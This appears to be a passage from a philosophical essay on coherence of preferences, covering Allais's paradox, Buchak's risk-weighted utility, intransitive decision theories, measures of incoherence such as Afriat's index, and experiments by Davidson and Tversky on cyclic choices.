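If a banana tastes the same to Kurt beside a peach as beside an apple, his preferences are cyclic. But for him to be a counterexample to the claim that preferences can't be thoroughly incoherent, it must also be true that no defensible theory permits his cycle and that one cycle is enough to put him far from the axioms. To test the claim, we need a list of the defensible theories and a way to measure distance from their axioms, and the claim's defenders seldom supply these.

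### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described what became the best-known breach of expected utility theory. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- D: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing

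Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. They won't risk a certain million for a chance at five million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept a risk of nothing that is one percentage point higher in return for a chance at a bigger prize.

Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and k. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1k, so k must be below 1.1. Preferring C to D requires 0.1k > 0.11, so k must be above 1.1. No value of k fits both preferences.

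Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, lists three possible responses. One can call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears, or reject expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the theory. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one. Expected utility theory multiplies each gain by the probability p of doing at least that well. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), where the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely gains count for less than their probability. With this r and k = 2, the four gambles have these values:

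- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

The agent therefore prefers A to B and C to D. Any k between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same result. The theory also allows the preferences of the man who chose a sure $1 million over an even chance of $3 million, since r can take the values 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the weights that fitted his preferences.

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that the theory permits every preference that expected utility theory permits and many more. Buchak proves a representation theorem for it from strictly weaker axioms. She argues that people who satisfy those axioms are rational because they have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them. In one of her examples, someone chooses between a stable job with utility 4 and a start-up with expected utility 4.01. If r(p) = p², the start-up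 is worth only 3.10, because he gives less weight to gains he may not get. If r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88. Neither attitude is clearly a mistake about how to get what he wants.

A drawback of the theory is that it can lead an agent to pay to avoid information. Suppose the gambles A and B depend on a draw from 100 tickets. Both pay $1 million on 89 of them. On the other eleven, A still pays $1 million, while B pays $5 million on ten and nothing on one. Our agent prefers A. But if she learned that the winning ticket was one of the eleven, B would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and she would switch to B. Knowing this, she would pay a little not to be told whether it was, although she would certainly do better by refusing to pay and keeping A whatever she heard. According to Briggs, Buchak replies that this better plan isn't available to her because she can't decide now what she will choose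 later. Briggs still worries that the theory "might rationalize too much".

Buchak's theory may also rationalise too little. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that a certain million isn't certain to make life go well, since the winner may fall ill or lose the money in a crash. Grouping outcomes can change their risk-weighted value, so Buchak applies her theory only to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the utility scale, the agent with r(p) = p² preferred B to A, by 0.900 to 0.887, and still preferred C to D. Other powers of p didn't restore Allais's pattern. A smaller standard deviation did, but they think it would require an implausible confidence that the million will make life better. One could reply that people may decide for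 themselves how much detail to consider, but then whether someone who makes the Allais choices satisfies Buchak's theory depends on how far ahead he looks.

### Theories that allow gaps or cycles

Other theories give up completeness, which is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. Easwaran starts with credences and utilities and derives a ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked, such as life in the army and life in the priesthood.

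Yet it may be hard to give up only completeness. Suppose a woman scores lives for adventure and for peace, and prefers one life to another only if it scores at least as well on both and better on one. The army scores 10 for adventure and 0 for peace, the priesthood 0 and 10, and teaching 4 and 4. So she has no preference between teaching and either of the others. If she compares gambles by their average scores, her preferences satisfy independence, and she prefers a coin toss between the army and the priesthood to teaching, because the toss averages 5 on both. But however the coin lands, she will get a life she doesn't prefer to teaching.

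Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one of the other's. He shows that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete. He then develops a consistent theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. So a defensible theory that gives up completeness may have to give up independence too.

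Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and, independently, the decision analyst David Bell proposed in 1982, does not require preferences to be transitive. On this theory, people compare what they would get from an option with what they would have got from the alternative, and they give large differences disproportionate weight. Suppose the utilities of three gambles depend on the roll of a die.

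| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let a difference of 1 count as 1 and a difference of 2 count as 3. Compared with y, x is worse by 1 on the first four numbers and better by 2 on the last two. The total is −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the agent prefers x to y. By the same calculation she prefers y to z and z to x.

The three gambles offer the same utilities with the same chances, but she would still prefer x to y if we added a tiny bonus to each of y's prizes. She would then violate stochastic dominance, which requires her to prefer a gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, reports Christian Tarsney's suggestion that this requirement might be the only thing all reasonable decision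 theories have in common. If so, regret theory isn't reasonable unless we count regret as part of each outcome. One can defend her this way, by saying that regret is unpleasant and she is right to try to avoid it, but doing so redescribes the options.

In its original form, regret theory still ranks outcomes that are certain by their utilities, so it can't represent Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences among his three jobs. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory that can. It gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, rather than a utility to each outcome. The number is positive if the agent prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The agent compares two lotteries by averaging φ over every pair of prizes they might yield. The theory represents Mr. S.'s preferences if φ(a, b), φ(b, c) and φ(c, a) are all 1.

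Fishburn's theory also gives Mr. S. an answer to the objection that, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. He can choose a lottery that gives him a 1/3 chance of each job. Compared with job a, its value is (1/3)φ(a, a) + (1/3)φ(b, a) + (1/3)φ(c, a) = 0 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 0, so he is indifferent between the lottery and job a. The same is true for b and c. He therefore prefers nothing on offer to the lottery, though once it assigns him a job he will again prefer another.

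A further argument for allowing cycles comes from science. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, imagines scientists who rank three theories by three equally important criteria. From best to worst, the rankings are A, B, C for explanatory power; B, C, A for support by data; and C, A, B for simplicity. A then beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Baumann responds to the suggestion that the scientists should score each theory on each criterion and add up the scores by saying that this assumes a single quality of goodness behind the three criteria, and that nobody has said what it is.

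### What a longer list costs

Adding a theory to the list can bring an agent closer to satisfying a theory on it, but can't move her further away. A longer list therefore makes the impossibility claim easier to establish, but the claim then rules out less.

| Theory | Axioms it gives up | Whom it admits | Whom it still excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | People who maximise expected utility | People who make the Allais choices |
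| Risk-weighted utility | Independence | People who make the Allais choices | The woman with the egg and the album |
| A theory with gaps | Completeness, and perhaps independence | The woman with the egg and the album | Mr. S. |
| Regret theory | Transitivity, for gambles | The agent who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x | Mr. S. |
| Fishburn's theory | Transitivity and independence | Mr. S. and the coin-toss creature | Someone who prefers x to y, but prefers a coin toss between them to x |

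Fishburn's theory allows the coin-toss creature's preferences because we can set φ to 1 for every entry in its table, and we could do the same for any other table. Five options make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of strict preferences among them. Only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of these are transitive, one for each ranking of the five options. If the options are certain outcomes, expected utility theory and Buchak's theory both allow only these 120, since they disagree only about gambles. Fishburn's theory allows all 1,024. If his theory is defensible, the impossibility claim is true of preferences among certain outcomes only because it rules out no such preferences.

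The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to account for this when testing theories. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that subtracts the share of random choices that would fit a theory from the share of people whose choices do fit it. If everyone in a group had transitive preferences among five options, a theory requiring transitivity would score 100% − 11.7% = 88.3%. Fishburn's theory would score zero, whatever the group preferred.

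The list is also likely to grow. Easwaran's 2026 paper extends Buchak's theory to people who give infinitely more weight to the worst outcome, or the best, than to those in between, and their preferences still satisfy stochastic dominance. An advocate of the impossibility claim can accept additions like this, because these people still rank guaranteed outcomes in order. But she can't accept a theory that permits every table, so she must argue that no such theory is defensible. Mr. S.'s lottery and Baumann's scientists make that harder.

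### Ways to measure distance

Suppose she succeeds, so that every theory on the list excludes cycles among certain outcomes. We then need to measure how far an agent's preferences are from any order. A simple measure, which Patrick Slater proposed in 1961, is the smallest number of pairwise preferences we would have to reverse to obtain an order. For the woman with the umbrella, we would have to reverse one of her three preferences.

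The painter, who prefers one colour to another when the first is at most three places clockwise from the second, needs six of 21 preferences reversed. A second painter, who prefers the first colour when it is one, two or four places clockwise from the second, needs seven reversed. But both painters have 14 cyclic trios, so they would be equally incoherent if we counted trios instead.

In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed finding the largest set of someone's choices that a single ranking could explain. For strict choices between pairs, this is equivalent to counting reversals, because discarding a choice breaks the same cycles as reversing it. The two measures differ for shopping, because a single purchase shows that the buyer chose one basket over every other basket she could afford.

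Neither measure reflects how serious an inconsistency is. The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index does, by measuring how much of her money a shopper wastes. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a woman spends $10 on two apples and four pears. She could have bought four apples and two pears for $8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four apples and two pears, when two apples and four pears would have cost $8. Each week she could have bought the other basket and kept $2, so no ranking that places more fruit above less fits both purchases.

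To calculate the index, we count a purchase as evidence of a preference only if the shopper could have afforded the other basket with a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradiction disappears. At e = 0.9 she still has $9 each week, more than enough for the $8 basket, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 she has exactly $8, with nothing left over, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is 0.8, which means we can treat her as maximising utility if we allow her to waste 20% of her money.

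If the more expensive fruit had cost $1.01 instead of $2, she would have spent $6.04 each week when the other basket cost $6.02, and her index would have been about 0.997. But Houtman and Maks's measure would have been the same at either price, because a single ranking can fit only one of her two purchases.

For people who make the Allais choices, the distance from expected utility theory also depends heavily on the measure. If we count reversals, we have to change one of their two preferences to fit the theory. If we instead measure lost expected utility and set k = 1.11, the theory agrees that C is better than D, and B's expected utility is 0.89 + 0.111 = 1.001, so choosing A loses only 0.001. We can make the loss as small as we like by choosing k closer to 1.1.

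Measures can also be relative to a particular theory. *Relaxed Optimization* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) proposes a measure based on how far a shopper departs from the conditions for an optimal purchase, and one can use it to compare her with any chosen class of preferences. An advocate of the impossibility claim could then calculate an agent's distance from each theory on the list and take the smallest.

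Similar measures exist for credences. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather, and pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on each. She spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1, so she loses 20 cents. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by such guaranteed losses, relative to the size of the bets. Julia Staffel compares measures of this kind with ones based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences. In this example, 0.5 in each is among the nearest coherent pairs. Each credence changes by 0.1, so the total distance is 0.2, which matches the 20-cent loss.

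The best measure may depend on what the measurement is for. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, suggests interpreting people by finding the coherent preferences closest to their own. She mentions three meanings of "closest": differing least from their actual preferences, preserving the values they would endorse when thinking clearly, and fitting best with the rest of their psychology, including what they say. If no match is close, the interpreter will find the person unintelligible and conclude that the person isn't acting intentionally. This is nearly the impossibility claim, but the three meanings may select different coherent preferences, and Buchak doesn't say how far away the closest match can be.

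### What coin tosses score

A high score for coherence means little until we know what someone would score by chance. Three options allow eight possible sets of strict pairwise preferences, and only two are cyclic. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would therefore have a 75% chance of transitive preferences.

With five options, her chance of perfect transitivity falls to 11.7%, but she would still usually be close to some order.

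| Fewest reversals needed | Number of possible sets of preferences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 480 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 400 | 39.1% |
| 3 | 24 | 2.3% |

If someone settled each of her ten preferences among five options by coin toss, the ranking that fit them best would agree with about 8.7 of them on average. So if we learn that someone's preferences are 90% coherent in this sense, we have no reason to think they are more orderly than coin tosses. Preferences among five options are always at least 70% coherent.

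For any number of options, some order agrees with at least half of an agent's strict preferences between pairs. This is because each strict preference agrees with either a given order or its reverse, but not both, so at least one of the two orders must agree with half the preferences or more. Some order therefore agrees with at least 95 of the coin-toss creature's 190 choices, however the coins fell. Every possible agent is at least half coherent by this measure, but we learn nothing about agents from that, because it is equally true of a table of random numbers.

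Afriat's index needs a benchmark too. According to Cherchye and colleagues, economists don't agree on how high it must be for someone to count as nearly rational. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted his reasons were mostly sentimental, and others use 0.90 or 0.99. Cherchye and colleagues instead keep a shopper's budgets fixed, shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods among those budgets, and see how often the shuffled purchases score at least as high as the real ones. In one of their examples, nine purchases have an index of 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible arrangements score at least as high. This is fairly good evidence that the shopper wasn't choosing at random.

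The woman buying fruit does badly on this test. There are only two ways to arrange her purchases, the real one and one with the proportions swapped. If we swap them, she buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper, and her index rises from 0.8 to 1. Neither arrangement scores lower than the real one, so her 0.8 is no evidence that she nearly maximises utility.

Failing the test doesn't show that someone is incoherent, though. A man who always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, because he has no use for either in any other proportion, has perfectly coherent preferences. But his proportions are always the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and the test can't distinguish him from a random shopper. The result also depends on which theory we use. Cherchye and colleagues tested households' food purchases against a stricter theory, on which an extra dollar is always worth the same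 to the shopper. The purchases fitted this theory less well than ordinary utility maximisation, but the test distinguished 24% of the households from random shoppers at the 1% significance level, compared with 10% for ordinary utility maximisation.

### What threshold would an advocate have to defend?

An advocate of the impossibility claim has to say how many reversals are too many. With three options, if she allows even one reversal, everyone counts as close to coherent, but if she allows none, the woman choosing between three houses counts as far from coherent, although her preferences are easy to understand. With five options, allowing two reversals would count only 24 of the 1,024 possible sets of preferences as far from coherent.

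She can do better with more options. Twenty options make 190 pairs, and she might allow 19 reversals, so that some ordering must agree with at least 90% of the agent's preferences. A table filled in by coin tosses would have less than a one in a trillion chance of meeting this standard. People with a few cycles in their preferences would meet it, so this version of the claim is neither trivial nor obviously false.

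But it would make the wine judge a counterexample if her notebook matched the creature's table. The advocate could reply that we should look at all of the judge's preferences, not only those about wine. Suppose she also has orderly preferences among 200 other things and prefers every one of them to any wine. She now has preferences about 24,090 pairs, and some order disagrees with at most 95 of them, which is under 0.5%. Measured this way, she is very nearly coherent. This measure suits Davidson's argument, which is about the whole mind, but the claim then allows someone's preferences about one subject to be as incoherent as preferences can be.

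The advocate also needs a reason to set the limit at 19 reversals, since a limit of 30 would exclude nearly all coin-toss tables too. Because her claim is about every possible agent, the reason would have to come from what it is to have preferences, not from how people score in experiments. Davidson's argument gives some reason to think there is a limit, but no reason to prefer 19 to 30.

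## What do experiments show about how incoherent people's preferences are?

If thoroughly incoherent preferences are impossible, experiments should never find them. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have been looking since the 1950s, and Davidson was among the first. How much incoherence they found has depended heavily on what they asked people to choose between.

### Gambling with an afternoon's wages

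In 1954, nineteen male Stanford students turned up for what they thought was a job stapling papers at $1 an hour. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes invited them to gamble with two hours' pay instead, as described in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). The researchers first needed an event that people considered as likely to happen as not. Coins and ordinary dice didn't work, because most people preferred to bet on one side. A die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three worked for all nineteen.

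The experimenters then measured utilities roughly as Ramsey had proposed. They set the utility of losing 4¢ at −1 and of winning 6¢ at 1, and looked for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. For one student, winning 11¢ had a utility of about 3. They offered him a choice between two even-chance gambles. In the first he would win either 6¢ or 11¢, and in the second he would either lose 4¢ or win a larger sum. The first gamble's utilities add up to 4, so he should switch to the second when the larger sum has a utility of 5. He switched between 14¢ and 18¢. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have switched at 21¢.

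Each sum appears in several gambles, so a student's answers could conflict. For example, if winning 6¢ has utility 1 and losing 4¢ has utility −1, a gamble between winning 6¢ and losing the sum with utility −5 should be as good as one between losing 4¢ and losing the sum with utility −3, since 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all the checks, within the method's limits of accuracy. Two of the other four hadn't wanted to gamble with their pay. The last two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. Eight students came back days or weeks later, some twice, which allowed 48 comparisons between old and new measurements. Each measurement was a range of a few cents. The old and new ranges overlapped in 42 comparisons, including 23 in which they were identical.

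These results are impressive, but the test was easier to pass than it sounds. All the prizes were sums of money, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that everyone prefers more money to less, so cyclic preferences among the prizes could not show up. They also left out most of the checks that involved a sure gain or loss. When the comparison described above failed, as it did for a third of the students, they blamed the student's liking or dislike for gambling, changed one of the sums by a cent and measured the others again.

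### Records and repeated choices

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, used long-playing records instead of money. Seven music students completed three sessions each. In every session, a student chose between each pair of six records and then between gambles with records as prizes. The students knew that one of that session's choices would determine which record they took home.

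The experimenters had expected serious students of music to have stable attitudes to particular pieces, but only one of the seven had transitive preferences across all three sessions. In five of the 21 sessions, the student went through the pairs twice before the experimenters accepted a ranking even for that session. One student ranked some Handel sonatas first and said her attitude to Handel was in flux, because she had heard some wonderful sonatas of his the night before. Another was determined to prove his intelligence by being consistent and gave the records numerical weights, but his choices still conflicted.

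Davidson and Suppes used the utilities from the first two sessions to predict choices between gambles in the third. They picked gambles where the choice was hard to predict, and 254 of their 380 predictions (67%) were right, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They predicted 48 of 54 choices correctly for the student with transitive preferences, but 25 of 53 for another student.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, again used small sums of money. Seventeen students from a logic class each made 319 choices between gambles, which were paired by similar value to make the choices difficult. The experimenters could check 152 trios for cycles in each student's answers, half comparing gambles and half comparing differences in utility. Choosing by coin toss would have produced 38 cycles on average. Most students had far fewer than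 21, and the least consistent had 28.

Davidson later described another experiment he ran with Merrill Carlsmith. In the passage that Lee quotes, he reports that people's cycles gradually disappeared over six sessions, although nobody rewarded them or told them how they were doing. When he combined the choices from all the sessions and counted the option a person chose most often as the one she preferred, almost no inconsistencies remained. He concluded that people had consistent values from the start and became better at acting on them.

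But the choices themselves may have made people's preferences more consistent. Someone who had never compared two gambles might form a preference by choosing one, then stick to it. In that case, she had no ranking yet for her early choices to express. Davidson noted that just making choices alters later ones. His result fits both this explanation and the one on which early choices failed to express an existing ranking, but only the latter implies that the early inconsistencies were merely apparent.

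### Tversky's gambles

Some cycles remain when we combine a person's choices over many sessions. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce such cycles with five gambles, each of which paid a prize if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc and nothing otherwise. From gamble a to gamble e, the prize fell in steps of 25¢ while the chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24. Students saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as areas on the disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances and take the bigger prize when two gambles were close together, but to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

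He invited eighteen Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles twenty times. The table shows how often one student chose the gamble in each row over the gamble in each column.

| Gamble | Over b | Over c | Over d | Over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: $5.00, chance 7/24 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
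| b: $4.75, chance 8/24 | | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| c: $4.50, chance 9/24 | | | 16 | 12 |
| d: $4.25, chance 10/24 | | | | 17 |

The student usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but chose e over a 17 times out of 20. If we count him as preferring whichever gamble in each pair he chose more often, five of the ten trios form cycles, and we would have to reverse three preferences to get a consistent ranking. By that measure, his preferences were as far from a consistent ranking as preferences among five options can be. This result is partly due to chance, because he chose a over d nearly half the time (nine out of 20). If he actually slightly preferred a to d, two reversals would be enough.

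Six of the eight students had cycles of this kind, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. Because Tversky had selected these students, we can't infer that five people in eight have cyclic preferences. He wanted to know whether anyone could be made to choose in reliable cycles, not whether people's preferences are generally transitive. When he tried the gambles on 36 new students in a single session, 13 showed the pattern. Only six did when he moved the chances further apart, and eight when he moved the prizes closer together. The number of students with cycles depended on how he spaced the options, so we can't use a single figure from experiments like this to measure how incoherent people are.

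In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 undergraduates to choose between imaginary college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He kept 15 of the students and designed new sets of five applicants for each, based on how large a difference in ability that student seemed to notice. Their choices were cyclic in 30.7% of the trios of applicants. He would have expected 19.9% if the students had transitive preferences and made random errors.

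None of these fifteen students realised their preferences were intransitive. A few firmly denied it and asked to see the record. One of them looked at his choices and said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule he seemed to have followed, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices." Davidson thought everyone accepts the principles of decision theory, but this student seems to have accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it.

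Tversky also proved a theorem that helps explain where such cycles come from. Suppose someone compares two options one feature at a time, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. Fred did this when he compared meals by taste and price. If the options differ in three or more features, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if a difference always counts in proportion to its size. Otherwise, there will be a cycle somewhere, though an experimenter may have trouble finding it. Someone can therefore have cyclic preferences even if they consider every feature. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues compare explanations in which every feature counts with explanations in which people disregard some of them.

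### Cycles or noise?

Other psychologists doubt that Tversky found cyclic preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and concluded that each student might have had transitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also reconsider his data in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They think a claim of intransitivity needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

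One reason for doubt is that the choices a person makes most often can form a cycle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose a woman ranks three gambles, from best to worst, x, y, z on a third of occasions, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. She then chooses x over y two times out of three, and likewise y over z and z over x. If we take the gamble she chooses more often from each pair as the one she prefers, her preferences form a cycle.

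Tversky's student might be like this woman. Any ranking of a, c and e agrees with at most two of the three choices "a over c", "c over e" and "e over a". So if the student had some ranking on each occasion, however often it changed, we should expect him to make these choices at most 40 times out of 60. He made them 43 times, and chance could easily account for the extra three.

But this explanation makes the student less coherent than it seems to, because his ranking would have to change from one choice to the next, leaving him no lasting order of preference among the gambles. It also doesn't account for what the students said. One told Tversky that he took the higher prize when two gambles were nearly the same and the better chance when they were very different, which describes his choices well. If he was right about his method, he didn't need a new ranking for each choice.

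Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) wrote that there was still no consensus that any situation produces systematic violations of transitivity. They describe the main difficulty as telling "true violations" from "random errors". One way to do this is to ask the same questions twice. Suppose a man really prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. The chance that he picks x over y, y over z and z over x is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or about one in twelve. The chance that he does so in both rounds is 0.081², or about one in 150. If many people repeat the same cycle, random errors are a poor explanation, unless each person's errors in the two rounds are connected.

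People usually take longer to choose between options they like almost equally, so response times are evidence of how strong a preference is. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani use this evidence to distinguish some preferences from noise without assuming that the preferences are transitive. They conclude that most of the cycles they could assess were compatible with transitive preferences plus noise, but that a sizeable minority were not.

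### When prices and choices disagree

People can also contradict themselves by choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971, and it became known as preference reversal. Braga (2003) notes in *Preference Reversal* that several experiments have found the same thing, with people quite often choosing the gamble they value less.

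Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of $4 over a 20% chance of $18. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, she says $3.50 for the safer one and $5 for the riskier one. If she likes each gamble exactly as much as the price she gave for it, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, likes the riskier one as much as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and likes $3.50 as much as the safer gamble.

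Braga points out another way to read the result. Decision theorists usually assume procedure invariance, which means that different ways of measuring a preference give the same answer. But if her price doesn't show how much she likes a gamble compared with money, the cycle disappears. For example, she might have started from the $18 prize when setting her price and lowered it too little to account for the poor chance of winning.

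We can find out by offering her a choice between $4.25 and each gamble. If she chooses the long shot over $4.25 and $4.25 over the safer gamble, but the safer gamble over the long shot, her choices form a cycle regardless of the prices she gave. If she would rather have $4.25 than the long shot, she priced the long shot too high. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman ran a test of this kind in 1990 and attributed most reversals to overpricing.

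This makes preference reversal weaker evidence of cycles, but it doesn't make people's attitudes more coherent. Someone who asks $5 for a gamble and then chooses $4.25 over it has shown two different attitudes to it, and we need a reason to treat one as her preference and the other as a mistake. If neither is more truly her preference, there may be no fact about which of two gambles she prefers until someone asks her in a particular way.

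### Scores and second thoughts

Economists can study more people by asking them to spend budgets and then calculating how much money their choices waste. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman did this with over a thousand Dutch adults. Each participant divided 25 budgets between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Most were much more consistent than someone choosing at random, but many fell well short of perfect consistency.

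Results like these refute the claim that people's preferences are exactly coherent. Meacham and Weisberg think that evidence from people's choices also counts against this claim if preferences are states of mind rather than just dispositions to choose. It doesn't follow that people are far from coherent, and most scores are compatible with everyone being nearly coherent. But the scores don't show that everyone has to be nearly coherent, because they are evidence only about human psychology.

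It therefore makes sense to look for incoherence outside the usual groups of students and survey respondents. Camille and colleagues reported in 2011 that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, were more likely than others to make choices that no ranking could explain. If someone like this chose almost at random between familiar foods but could still explain what she wanted and work to get it, she would be a much better candidate for a counterexample than Tversky's student, whose cycles concerned five gambles and who presumably had orderly preferences about many other things. But making more inconsistent choices than other people is not enough, because a person's choices could still nearly fit some ranking.

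*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether people consider their inconsistent choices mistakes. Participants said which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then made choices that could violate those axioms. If their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, they could change the choices, give up the axiom or leave both as they were. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so.

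This supports part of what Davidson said. For the people who revised their choices, the axioms were their own standards, not just ones the experimenters had imposed. But their preferences were incoherent before they revised them, so the experiment also shows that someone can endorse an axiom and violate it. People who keep their choices after seeing the conflict are like the woman renting a house who stood by her cyclic preferences.

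### Cohen's argument

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that it can't be. To call someone's reasoning irrational, an experimenter needs a standard of good reasoning. Cohen thought such standards rest on ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases, which we collect and make systematic. If so, the people in the experiment have the ability to reason correctly, since the standard describes that ability. They may still make mistakes because they are tired, distracted or confused by the question, just as fluent speakers sometimes say ungrammatical sentences. But experiments can't show that their underlying competence is faulty, he concluded.

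Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already raised a difficulty for this kind of view. Many people think that after a long run of heads, a coin is more likely to land tails, and some would still think so after careful reflection. If standards of reasoning come from whatever people accept on reflection, then this counts as good reasoning for them, which is hard to believe. One could appeal to experts' intuitions instead, but then ordinary people might lack the competence that the standard describes.

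Another objection is that recognising good reasoning may be a different ability from reasoning well. Someone can agree that preferences ought to be transitive and still use a method of choosing that makes their own preferences cyclic. The cycles in the choices of Tversky's students nearly always ran in the direction he had predicted, and at least one student could describe the rule that produced them, so the cycles weren't just occasional slips.

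Even if Cohen is right, his argument doesn't support the impossibility claim. If the student's cycles are errors of performance, the student may still have had cyclic preferences for five weeks. If the student thinks about his rule and still finds it reasonable, Cohen's way of finding standards gives us a reason to say that the rule is rational for him. That would save the student's rationality by giving up transitivity as a standard, but his preferences would still be cyclic.

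### Does scoring assume coherence?

Some methods of analysing choices guarantee that the experimenter will find coherent preferences. Lee points out that when someone chose x over y and later y over x, Davidson and Suppes treated her as indifferent. They therefore had no way to discover that people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains. Kahneman and Tversky, who didn't treat such reversals as indifference, discovered this. Davidson and Marschak remarked that treating cycles the same way would probably make indifference "all-pervasive." On that method, the coin-toss creature would count as indifferent between nearly all of its options, even though it takes the apple over the pear every time.

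In the experiment with records, Davidson and Suppes allowed for error by introducing a threshold. If two gambles differed in utility by less than the threshold, the student might choose either. They then looked for the smallest threshold that made each student's choices fit some set of utilities. As they admitted, a large enough threshold will "rationalize" any choices. A good fit therefore shows nothing by itself, so they used the utilities to predict new choices.

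We can count reversals without making the same assumption. Three of the preferences of Tversky's student disagree with the nearest order whether or not he has that order in mind, just as a potato differs from a sphere whether or not it was meant to be one. We make the assumption when we call the three preferences errors, which is a testable claim about what caused them. If they are random errors, they should be more common when two options are nearly equal in value, they shouldn't favour one direction around a cycle, and they should mostly disappear when we combine enough choices. The reversals in Davidson and Carlsmith's results did mostly disappear when choices were combined, but those of Tversky's student did not.

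The experiments have to assume that people's tastes stay the same for a while. The psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1954 that without this assumption no experiment on choice could mean anything and the theory of choice would be empty. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper doubts that this follows as easily as Edwards thought. Even if Edwards was right, stable tastes needn't be transitive, as with the monkey choosing fruit.

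Most of these experiments couldn't test completeness, because they had no way to detect gaps in people's preferences. Tversky made his students choose one gamble from every pair and didn't let them say they were indifferent. Davidson and Marschak also made their students choose. They wrote that if a student refused, they could "reject the subject, not the hypothesis", though nobody refused. The woman who prefers neither the Fabergé egg nor her wedding album would have had to pick one, and the experimenters would have recorded a preference she didn't have.
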